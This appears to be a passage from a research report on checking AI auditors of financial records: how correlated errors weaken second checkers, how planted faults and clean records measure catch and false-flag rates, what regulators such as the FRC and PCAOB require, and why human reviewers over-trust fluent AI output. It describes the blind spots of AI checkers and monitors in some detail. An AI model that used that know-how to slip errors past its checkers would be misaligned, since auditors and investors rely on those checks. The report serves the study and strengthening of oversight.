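These percentages follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a real audit, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. When they vary the common-cause share between 80% and 95%, and the internal team's chance of reporting between 40% and 80%, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%.

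A score of 3 means that an auditor combines several developers' models with a deterministic check. The higher figures depend on the shakier assumption that only 5% of such an auditor's misses have a common cause. The 5% comes from the engineering standard for diverse electronics, but models from different developers share far more errors. If the deterministic check helps only with the faults it was written to find, the internal team's 51.6% drops to 30.6% and the external firm's 77.3% drops to 45.8%. The internal team with different components still beats the external firm with the same model, so that comparison is more reliable than any of the individual numbers.

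The calculation also leaves out the faults that people find themselves. An internal team that tests invoices by hand, as many do, would find more than 5.9%.

### Objections to taking the lowest score

The argument for using the lowest score is that someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion has to defeat only one kind of independence. An auditor controlled by the company can sign anything, an honest auditor who shares the company's blind spots will miss the same faults, and altered records can support any conclusion. An average would hide this weakness, because an audit with scores of 3, 3 and 0 would get a 2.

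One objection is that the three scales have no common unit. In an audit with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the lowest score is for control, but in Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model the components are weaker, since the auditor catches 51% of faults and reports 60% of those it catches. Splitting one level of one scale into two would also change some grades without any change in the audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection. They say the scales must meet the requirement that equal scores stand for comparable strength, but they haven't proved that the scales meet it.

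Other cautious rules might also work better. The paper compares several rules across all 64 combinations of scores. The average overstated an audit's worst-case protection in 92% of combinations, the minimum in 27%, and the product of the three scores in 16%. The product also ranked the audits slightly more accurately. The paper keeps the minimum partly because it understates protection less often than the product (in 23% of combinations, against 34%), and partly because readers can look up the level that a grade of 1 refers to, whereas a product of 6 doesn't correspond to a defined level. Averaging looks clearly worse under these assumptions, but if self-review is assumed to have a 20% chance of leading to a report, instead of no chance, the average ranks audits better than the minimum does.

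A single grade can also hide large differences between audits. The internal team, at 51.6%, and the regulator's auditor, at 0%, both get a grade of 1. The paper therefore requires an audit to publish all three scores, with the grade as a summary. It had also suggested a minimum of 2 on every score for high-risk systems, but an audit that just meets this minimum surfaces 45.8% in the worst case, which is less than the internal team surfaces, even though that team fails the minimum. The paper now calls such minimums placeholders until someone has measured how well audits at each level perform.

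The model's most serious gap is that it doesn't penalize false findings, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would look perfect. Ghanem and Al-Bander say a penalty is the next thing to add. Until then, their protocol requires any auditor with a measured detection record to publish its false-flag rate alongside that record.

### Planting faults for a second checker to find

To find errors that both AI auditors missed, the company could have people examine a random sample of the invoices that both passed. But if seven duplicates remain among 9,986 invoices, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them only about 7% of the time. Planting faults in the invoices avoids having to find such rare errors by chance.

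The company copies its records and plants 1,000 faults in the copy, such as duplicate bills with altered numbers or supplier names. It runs the AI auditor on the copy and records which faults the auditor misses. Then it gives the second checker the same copy, without the AI auditor's report. The share of the missed faults that the second checker finds is the catch rate, which can replace the assumed 9.9% or 50.9%. The second checker's score on all 1,000 faults would overstate this rate, because the AI auditor can find most of them anyway.

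At a 10% miss rate, about 100 of the 1,000 planted faults remain for the test. If the second checker catches 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from roughly 40% to 60%. That interval is wide, but it would rule out the model's figures for both a checker from the same family (9.9%) and the best arrangement (85.9%).

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many faults. The test also needs more planted faults if the first auditor is better. If it misses only 2%, 5,000 faults must be planted to leave 100 that it missed. Results for each type of fault are less certain than the overall result. With four types and 25 missed faults of each, a catch rate of about half has an interval of roughly 30% to 70%.

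The faults also have to differ from one another. Suppose the company makes its 1,000 faults from a small set of templates, and the 100 misses come from only 20 templates. The checker may catch all or none of the faults from each template, in which case the company learns about as much as it would from 20 faults.

Song's experiment with 150 planted errors comes close to this design. In one round, a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and missed 94. The published counts imply that another session of the same model caught 8 of those 94 (9%) and that GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%). The intervals are about 4% to 16% and 22% to 41%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 found 63% of the errors that Opus had already found, twice its rate on those Opus had missed.

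GPT-5.4 may again have done better partly because it is the stronger reviewer. Opus also produced the planted errors, which may have made them unlike natural ones. Song's scoring program could also credit a reviewer that pointed to the right line without identifying the problem.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a larger version of this test for audits of AI agents. Researchers would plant each of the four fault types, as well as records the provider had invented, and test auditors at every level of shared components. They would include panels of at least three auditors to test whether some faults escape every auditor.

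### Clean records for counting false flags

A checker's catch rate means little unless it is also tested on records without errors. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) planted errors in the published accounts of large American companies and tested 14 models on 62 accounts with an error and 43 without. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, caught all 62 errors but also flagged all 43 clean accounts, so their verdicts did not distinguish between the two groups.

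Most of the false flags that Panda examined, all from GPT-4.1, contained correct arithmetic. The model added up Cisco's listed current assets, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with the stated total of $35.0 billion, but the simplified accounts had left out the other assets. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it gave the models a checklist of sums that hold only when every item is listed. Ordinary software also raised false flags when it applied more rules. A program with 15 rules caught about half of the errors in the full collection and raised no false flags, but with 30 rules it caught every error and flagged every clean account.

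AI auditors of agents' records can be just as prone to false alarms. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, made three versions of each record, with zero, one and two planted faults. DeepSeek's V4 Pro reported at least one fault in 98 of the 100 clean versions. It named both planted faults in 78 of the 100 versions that had two, but it also reported other findings in 57 of those 78.

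*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test that pairs each planted outdated clause with a matching correct one. A checker's score is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, so a checker that flags everything scores zero. A catch counts only if the checker gives the right reason, which guards against lucky guesses.

The clean set also has to be large. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider whose instrument raised no false flags on 60 clean cases. That result is compatible with a false-flag rate of up to about 6%, or about 600 false alarms on 10,000 invoices. If the company uses real invoices as its clean set, someone also has to investigate the flags, because a few of those invoices may contain unnoticed faults.

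A false-flag rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed clean copies of scientific papers, and a panel judged which of their criticisms were clearly false. On astrophysics papers, a more structured prompt cut the false share of GPT-5.5's criticisms from 8.7% to 3.4% but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%. These percentages can mislead because they also depend on how many criticisms a system makes. On machine learning papers, the same change reduced GPT-5.5's false criticisms from 12 to 9, but their share rose because its total number of criticisms fell from 131 to 69.

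### Realistic faults and a correct answer key

Formatting can reveal that a fault was planted. In Panda's accounts, a planted change of 0.5% could turn $532 million into $534.66 million in a document that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 caught every error when the figures were left unrounded, with no false flags. After Panda rounded the planted figures to match the rest, the model caught 79%. A company would overrate its checker in the same way if its planted invoices used a different date format from the real ones.

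Real faults also come in clusters. In five of Xue's six comparisons, an auditor was less likely to report a given fault when the same step contained a second one. The median drop across the six was 27 percentage points, though only three of the drops were statistically significant. Tests that plant one fault per record may therefore overstate how well a checker would perform on records where faults cluster.

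The answer key can be wrong too. In an earlier version of the test, Xue changed one field to create a harder case and didn't notice that the change broke a second rule. The key listed only one of the two faults, so an auditor that reported the other lost marks for a correct finding. For the new version, two separately written programs had to identify exactly the same broken rules in each record.

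Real cases avoid the problem of artificial faults. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) draws its cases from accounts that companies later restated and from enforcement actions by the US securities regulator. But it covers only frauds that somebody caught, and reports of them may be in a model's training data. A company could combine the two approaches by basing its planted faults on its own past cases.

### Testing on the auditor's own false findings

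The company can plant duplicates to test for misses because real duplicates come from suppliers, clerks and fraudsters, and it can imitate them. But false findings come from the AI auditor itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and poor at catching the ones a particular model tends to make. To measure how often the second checker approves false findings, the company therefore needs a collection of false findings that its own AI auditor has actually made.

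*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a test of this kind using mathematics problems whose answers were known but hidden from the checker. The checker, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a much larger one. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. The models are old, and each sample contained only about 70 to 170 wrong answers, but the direction of the difference is a reason to repeat the test whenever the company upgrades its AI auditor, even if the checker stays the same.

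A stronger checker, GPT-4.1, accepted only 5% of the wrong answers on a harder set of problems. It also rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also show that, without known answers, a checker can underestimate the error rate. In a system that retrained a model on the answers its checker had rejected, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A company that judges its AI auditor by how often the second checker objects could be falsely reassured in the same way.

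The same collection of errors can help predict whether more checks would be worth adding. Han suggests having the checker judge each known error more than once. Suppose it accepts 30% of false findings each time. If its verdicts were unrelated, it would accept 9% of them twice. If it accepts 15% twice, the correlation is about 0.3, and further checks will add much less than they would if the verdicts were unrelated. In Han's model, where half of the answers are initially right, five such checks in a row leave 4.7% of the accepted answers wrong, compared with 0.2% if the verdicts were unrelated.

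When a company has no such collection, experts can check a sample of what the checker accepted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert review of 100 of the 14,274 claims that an AI checker had accepted. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second AI judge had disputed. Of the 11 disputed claims in the sample, 3 were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. After adjusting for the extra disputed claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with an interval of 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 claims.

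All five errors were small departures from the guideline. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170. An expert can spot that error only by looking up the number, so the reliability of a sample like this depends on how carefully its human reviewers check it.

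## What do human reviewers and audit regulators contribute?

Every arrangement described so far leaves some work to people, who must settle disagreements between two checkers, read a sample of the findings both accepted, and judge whether a remedy is worth its cost. In a financial audit, a person also signs the opinion and is responsible for it. Regulators mostly let audit firms decide how closely human reviewers examine an AI system's work.

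### The UK regulator's guidance

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for the technical teams that develop AI tools at audit firms. It separates three risks:

- The tool's output is deficient. For example, it invents a contract term or leaves one out.
- The audit team misuses a sound output. If a tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts, an auditor may mistake this for a summary of the whole contracts and overlook other obligations.
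- The firm's methodology doesn't meet auditing standards. A tool may examine every transaction but give weaker evidence about each one than an auditor would get by testing a sample. A firm that overlooks this difference will claim too much.

Only the first is an error by the AI system. Even if a perfect second checker confirmed every output, an auditor could still misread one or rely on it for more than it can support.

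The FRC describes four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output. A firm can design the tool well, for instance by making it cite the passage behind each statement. It can test the tool for a particular use before audit teams rely on it, which the FRC calls certification. It can train staff and set rules on when and how they use the tool. Finally, people can review the output or oversee the tool as it works.

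The FRC accepts a lighter review if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing reveals less about how the tool will behave, so the review may need to be more thorough.

The FRC also accepts a higher risk of mistakes from a tool if the audit is still safer overall. For example, searching all 10,000 invoices and missing some duplicates may be better than checking 50 flawlessly.

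The FRC wants human reviewers to be competent to spot the likely errors and to check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. They may also form an independent view, for example by listing the main risks in the accounts and comparing that list with the tool's. This is close to blind reperformance if they write their list before seeing the tool's, but the FRC does not specify the order.

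### Two examples with different amounts of review

The FRC illustrates its approach with a hypothetical firm that uses two AI tools. One summarises a company's board minutes and flags what may matter to the audit. The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, and to look more closely at any passage that is surprising or affects the risk assessment.

The other tool chooses which sales contracts to test. A language model looks for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, such as refund terms or bonuses, and ordinary software turns those signs into a risk score. Auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. The auditor considers only whether the results as a whole fit what the team knows about the company, and nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract.

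| | Board minutes | Contract selection |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool produces | A summary | A list of riskier contracts |
| What people read | All the minutes | The selected contracts, and any passage the tool refers to them |
| How people could find a false statement or classification | Comparing the summary with the minutes | Testing the selected contract |
| How people could find an omission | Reading the minutes | Mostly through other audit work |
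| Main support for relying on the tool | The auditor's own reading | Tests before the firm released it |

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 500 contracts. If it wrongly rates one of those 60 as risky, the auditors waste some time on it. But under this procedure nobody has a reason to open the other 440, including any that the tool wrongly rated as safe.

The firm has some protection against such misses. It tests the tool on varied contracts beforehand, tells auditors to watch for signs that the selection has gone wrong, and may do other work on revenue. The model also refers a contract to a person when it is uncertain. But that depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and agents rarely detect their mistakes when nothing is visibly broken.

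The FRC reasons that the tool's test results are a good guide to its results in use because nobody corrects individual classifications. That holds only as long as clients' contracts resemble the test contracts. A reviewer could check this directly by reading a random sample of the 440 unselected contracts.

The FRC itself used an AI tool to convert the guidance into a web page, where it warns that no person has verified the conversion and refers readers to the original PDF. This is reasonable because any reader can check the page against the PDF, whereas investors who rely on an audit can't check it against the company's bank records.

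### Current rules and proposals

According to Raconteur, an FRC review in June 2025 found that the six biggest accountancy firms used AI widely, but none had a formal process to monitor or quantify its effect on audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm can't tell whether its reviewers are catching a tool's mistakes.

The FRC's guidance nine months later covers this kind of monitoring, including a tool's patterns of failure and its effect on audits. But it says only that monitoring "may provide valuable information". It doesn't require firms to monitor their tools, and it isn't evidence that they have started. The binding rule is the UK's quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, which requires firms to have systems that give reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards. Many firms test their tools to satisfy it.

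In the United States, the PCAOB's rules on evidence still apply when an auditor uses AI. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, requires firms to identify risks to audit quality, which can include the use of technology-based tools, according to State of AI's *AI and the External Audit*. The standard has no special rules for AI, and the PCAOB postponed it to December 2026.

More specific measures are still proposals. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025) reports that a PCAOB working group recommended that the regulator issue guidance and test AI in the field. The group's report is dated May 2024, and the PCAOB released it in September 2025. The PCAOB speech *Building Tomorrow's Audit* suggested an innovation lab that would use anonymised workpapers from several firms to develop a standard format. Such a format would help a second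 checker, human or AI, find the evidence behind a conclusion.

PCAOB leaders have been positive about AI but don't expect it to replace auditors. George Botic, then the acting chair, said AI could reduce the risk of missing unusual patterns but could also erode the core qualities of an effective auditor (NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* (2025)). Jim Logothetis, the current chair, thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026)).

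The IIA's general standards set the minimum for internal auditors. Someone else must be able to repeat the work from the audit records, so writing "the AI checked it" is not enough. The standards don't specify how much AI output a person must check. A columnist in Internal Auditor, the IIA's magazine, suggested in August 2026 that this should depend on the stakes, with less checking for output such as a summary of a team discussion. That is a sensible way to allocate time, but the person has to judge the stakes before knowing what the AI left out.

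PrimeGlobal, an association of accounting firms, reports in *The profession has embraced AI in audit. Governance is the next frontier* that many firms run AI procedures alongside the traditional manual ones because they don't know how inspectors will judge the AI work. This duplication, which PrimeGlobal regards as wasteful, is useful because a firm that does the work both ways could record every difference and find out which result was right. It would then have the measurements that the FRC found missing.

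### Why reviewers trust too much

People tend to accept what an automated system tells them without checking it enough. The FRC calls this automation bias and wants firms to warn staff that AI tools can sound fluent and confident when they are wrong.

Fluent writing also makes it harder to decide what to check. In *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, Farrell (2026) argues that reviewers struggle to find the weak areas because AI output looks excellent everywhere. A junior auditor who is unsure about a balance may leave a question in the margin or an untidy calculation. An experienced reviewer knows to look there, but an AI-generated workpaper may be neat even where it is wrong.

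Reviewers can also rely on the tool to select what they examine. CCAB's *Black box blues*, a scenario from a group of UK accountancy bodies, describes an audit team whose junior members examine only what the AI flags and stop looking for what it might have missed. Their documentation also gets thinner because everyone assumes the automated workpapers cover it. The suggested remedies include testing some items the AI didn't choose and independently checking that the data is complete. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

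Lack of time, like too much trust, can lead reviewers to defer to AI systems. METR's investigators had to defer to their analysis agents because they were short of time.

Over time, fewer people may know how to check AI recommendations. Auditors learn to recognize suspicious invoices partly by going through thousands of ordinary ones, work that firms now give to AI. A speaker from Deloitte said auditors must still review AI output, while one from PwC said the firm had slightly reduced its entry-level hiring (CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*). The FRC mentions the loss of human expertise as a risk to audit firms, but its guidance does not cover it.

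### Reviewers with and without an audit agent

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in AI-generated work. Their system carries out long research projects and records every step. Separate "audit agents" can search those records and answer a person's questions about them.

The researchers had AI write a paper about one of the system's projects, which was on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They then planted 36 errors that misrepresented what the code or records showed. Language models had proposed 75 errors, and the researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time allowed.

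Eight machine learning researchers then each had an hour to review the paper. The team randomly assigned four of them to work with the paper and code, without AI tools. The other four also had the project's full records and an audit agent.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
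| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the second group could also consult records that the first group never saw. Some of the planted errors may have been visible only in those records, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent. With four people in each group, one unusually good reviewer could also change the average a lot, and the researchers call the study preliminary.

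For an audit department, the low catch rate in both groups may matter more. Each reviewer with an agent found about a tenth of the planted errors. Together, those four reviewers found at most 14 different errors, so all of them missed at least 22 of the 36. The four without an agent found one error in total. The team had deliberately left out easy errors, so reviewers would probably do better on an ordinary mix. Still, a capable reviewer's signature after an hour with a report is weak evidence that it has no subtle errors.

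The agent didn't always give good advice. In one session, it reported a numerical error, and the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the number. The agent then explained that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its claim. A more trusting reviewer would have reported a false finding. The 19 findings from this group that matched no planted error could also be false, or they could be real errors.

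In a separate test without human reviewers, Queen and colleagues gave an audit agent 50 claims from a research report, 25 of which they had altered. On a measure that balances misses against false flags, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.5% with the project's records and 26.8% with the report alone. The improvement came from access to the records, since the model was the same.

The organisation of the records also mattered. In one project by a different AI system, all three auditing runs missed that someone had deleted a warning from the report. The records contained the evidence, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

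The two tests used different reports and errors, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The results still suggest that it's better to have an agent check every claim against the records than to rely on a person to think of the right questions.

In the project's case studies, people also caught errors in the system's reasoning. An economist working with the system on home insurance had to keep correcting it because it drew causal conclusions from purely descriptive data. In a genetics project, the system grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which makes no biological sense, and the researchers found this only when they audited the work afterwards. An AI auditor that blames the matching rule for the duplicate payments may be making the same kind of error that the economist corrected.

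### Redoing a random sample

If reviewers find few of the errors when they read a whole report, they may do better by thoroughly redoing a small part of it. Choosing that part at random lets them draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose an AI auditor makes 1,000 recommendations in a year and 5% are wrong. If a person redoes 59 chosen at random, the chance that all 59 are sound is about 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the person has about a 95% chance of encountering at least one that is wrong. In general, if a share *p* is wrong, a 95% chance of encountering an error requires a sample of *n* recommendations for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

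This assumes the person recognises every wrong recommendation. The last column shows the sample needed if the person notices only half of them.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Sample needed if the reviewer notices every error | Sample needed if the reviewer notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The assisted reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent study found about a tenth of the errors. At that rate, a reviewer would have a 26% chance of finding an error in a sample of 59. Redoing a recommendation from the source evidence should be more reliable than reading a paper, but the company can measure this by planting known faults in the sample, as it would to test an AI checker.

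The review should also hide the AI auditor's answer. For the duplicate invoices, the reviewer could receive pairs of similar invoices and decide which ones the company paid twice. The pairs should include some that the AI auditor flagged and some that it passed, because a reviewer who sees only flagged pairs knows what the AI auditor concluded about each one.

Finding one wrong recommendation doesn't correct the others. A sample of 59 would contain about three of the 50 wrong ones on average, leaving about 47 in use. The sample also estimates the error rate only roughly, since one error in 59 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 9%.

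If the reviewer finds no errors in the random sample, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the recommendations are wrong. Nearly 50 in 1,000 could still be wrong, and one of those could cost more than all the others combined. The company should therefore check the most consequential recommendations individually and use the sample to judge the rest.

A sample of recommendations also can't reveal problems that the AI auditor never reported, such as the seven missing duplicates.

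Redoing the work also cannot establish whether a remedy will succeed, which remains a prediction. The result applies only to the system that produced those 1,000 recommendations, so the company needs a new sample after the model or prompt changes.

The time a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to redo. Comparing two invoices may take a few minutes, but the audit tasks that Huang and colleagues used would take a person an estimated two to twelve hours each. At that rate, redoing 59 of them would take between 118 and 708 hours.

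### The exchange over whether AI can audit itself

A certified public accountant who signs work that an AI system helped produce is liable for it. *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why*, published in Accounting Today in May 2026, objects that no independent party has certified that the system is reliable. The article opened a debate in the trade magazine about what accountants need to know before they rely on AI.

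The argument rests on three conditions for a financial audit. The auditor must be independent of the company, have unrestricted access to its records and apply a standard that somebody else has set. With AI, the developer decides what "reliable" means, trains the system to meet that definition, evaluates the result and reports on it. In this argument, a system's statements about its own reliability are like a management representation, a company's assurance to its auditor that the auditor can't accept as proof.

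The article lists three failures that would matter to a CPA: omitting something important, inventing a source, and giving a different answer when someone rephrases the same facts. The second part, Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, draws a parallel with the 1930s, when the United States created its securities regulator and deposit insurer after self-policing had failed.

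Accounting Today's *Building the architecture before the crash* proposes that auditors issue the same kinds of opinions on AI systems that they issue on company accounts. If a developer won't show where its training data came from, the auditor would report a limit on the scope of the examination. If nobody can corroborate the system's evaluation of itself, the auditor would give at best a qualified opinion, which in a financial audit approves the accounts except for a stated problem.

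In June, a reader replied to these concerns in *'AI cannot audit itself' — a response* (Davis, 2026). In October, Germer argued that recent hallucinations in work by large firms gave the concerns more weight.

Outside the exchange, the Center for Human-AI Innovation in Society at George Mason University argues that people can't keep up with AI systems by themselves and should use AI to help audit them. METR's investigation supports this, since it wouldn't have been feasible without AI. The two positions are compatible if an AI system does the searching and someone independent of the developer controls the evidence and the conclusions.

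The opening article is right that a system's assurance about itself isn't independent evidence, but it also relies on such assurances. It quotes one of several AI models asked about their reliability as answering that "you cannot fully verify that I am reliable". Accounting Today's *The AI Pecora moment* goes further and presents the similar answers that systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in separate examinations as a finding. By the opening article's standard, these answers are management representations too. Their agreement adds little, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

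The paper also gives too little weight to checking the output. A CPA can trace a payment flagged as a duplicate to the bank statement without knowing how the model was trained. A certificate for the whole system wouldn't show that this payment was a duplicate. Certification matters more for omissions, where the CPA has no reported item to check and must rely partly on how well the system found known faults in the past.

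The FRC is less demanding about what that certification requires. It acknowledges that audit firms usually can't obtain a model's training data, and lets them use the model anyway if they take this into account when deciding how much to test it. This is more practical than insisting on full access, and tests on realistic cases probably reveal more about how a tool performs on audits than its training data would. But the firm that tests the tool may also have built it or paid for it, and the FRC leaves third-party assurance optional.

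Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reported in November 2025 that the AICPA, the professional body for American CPAs, sees accountants as well placed to evaluate AI systems because of their independence and experience with assurance. But accountants have a commercial interest in who does this work. They would also need technical help to judge, for example, whether a test set resembles the contracts a tool will handle in use.
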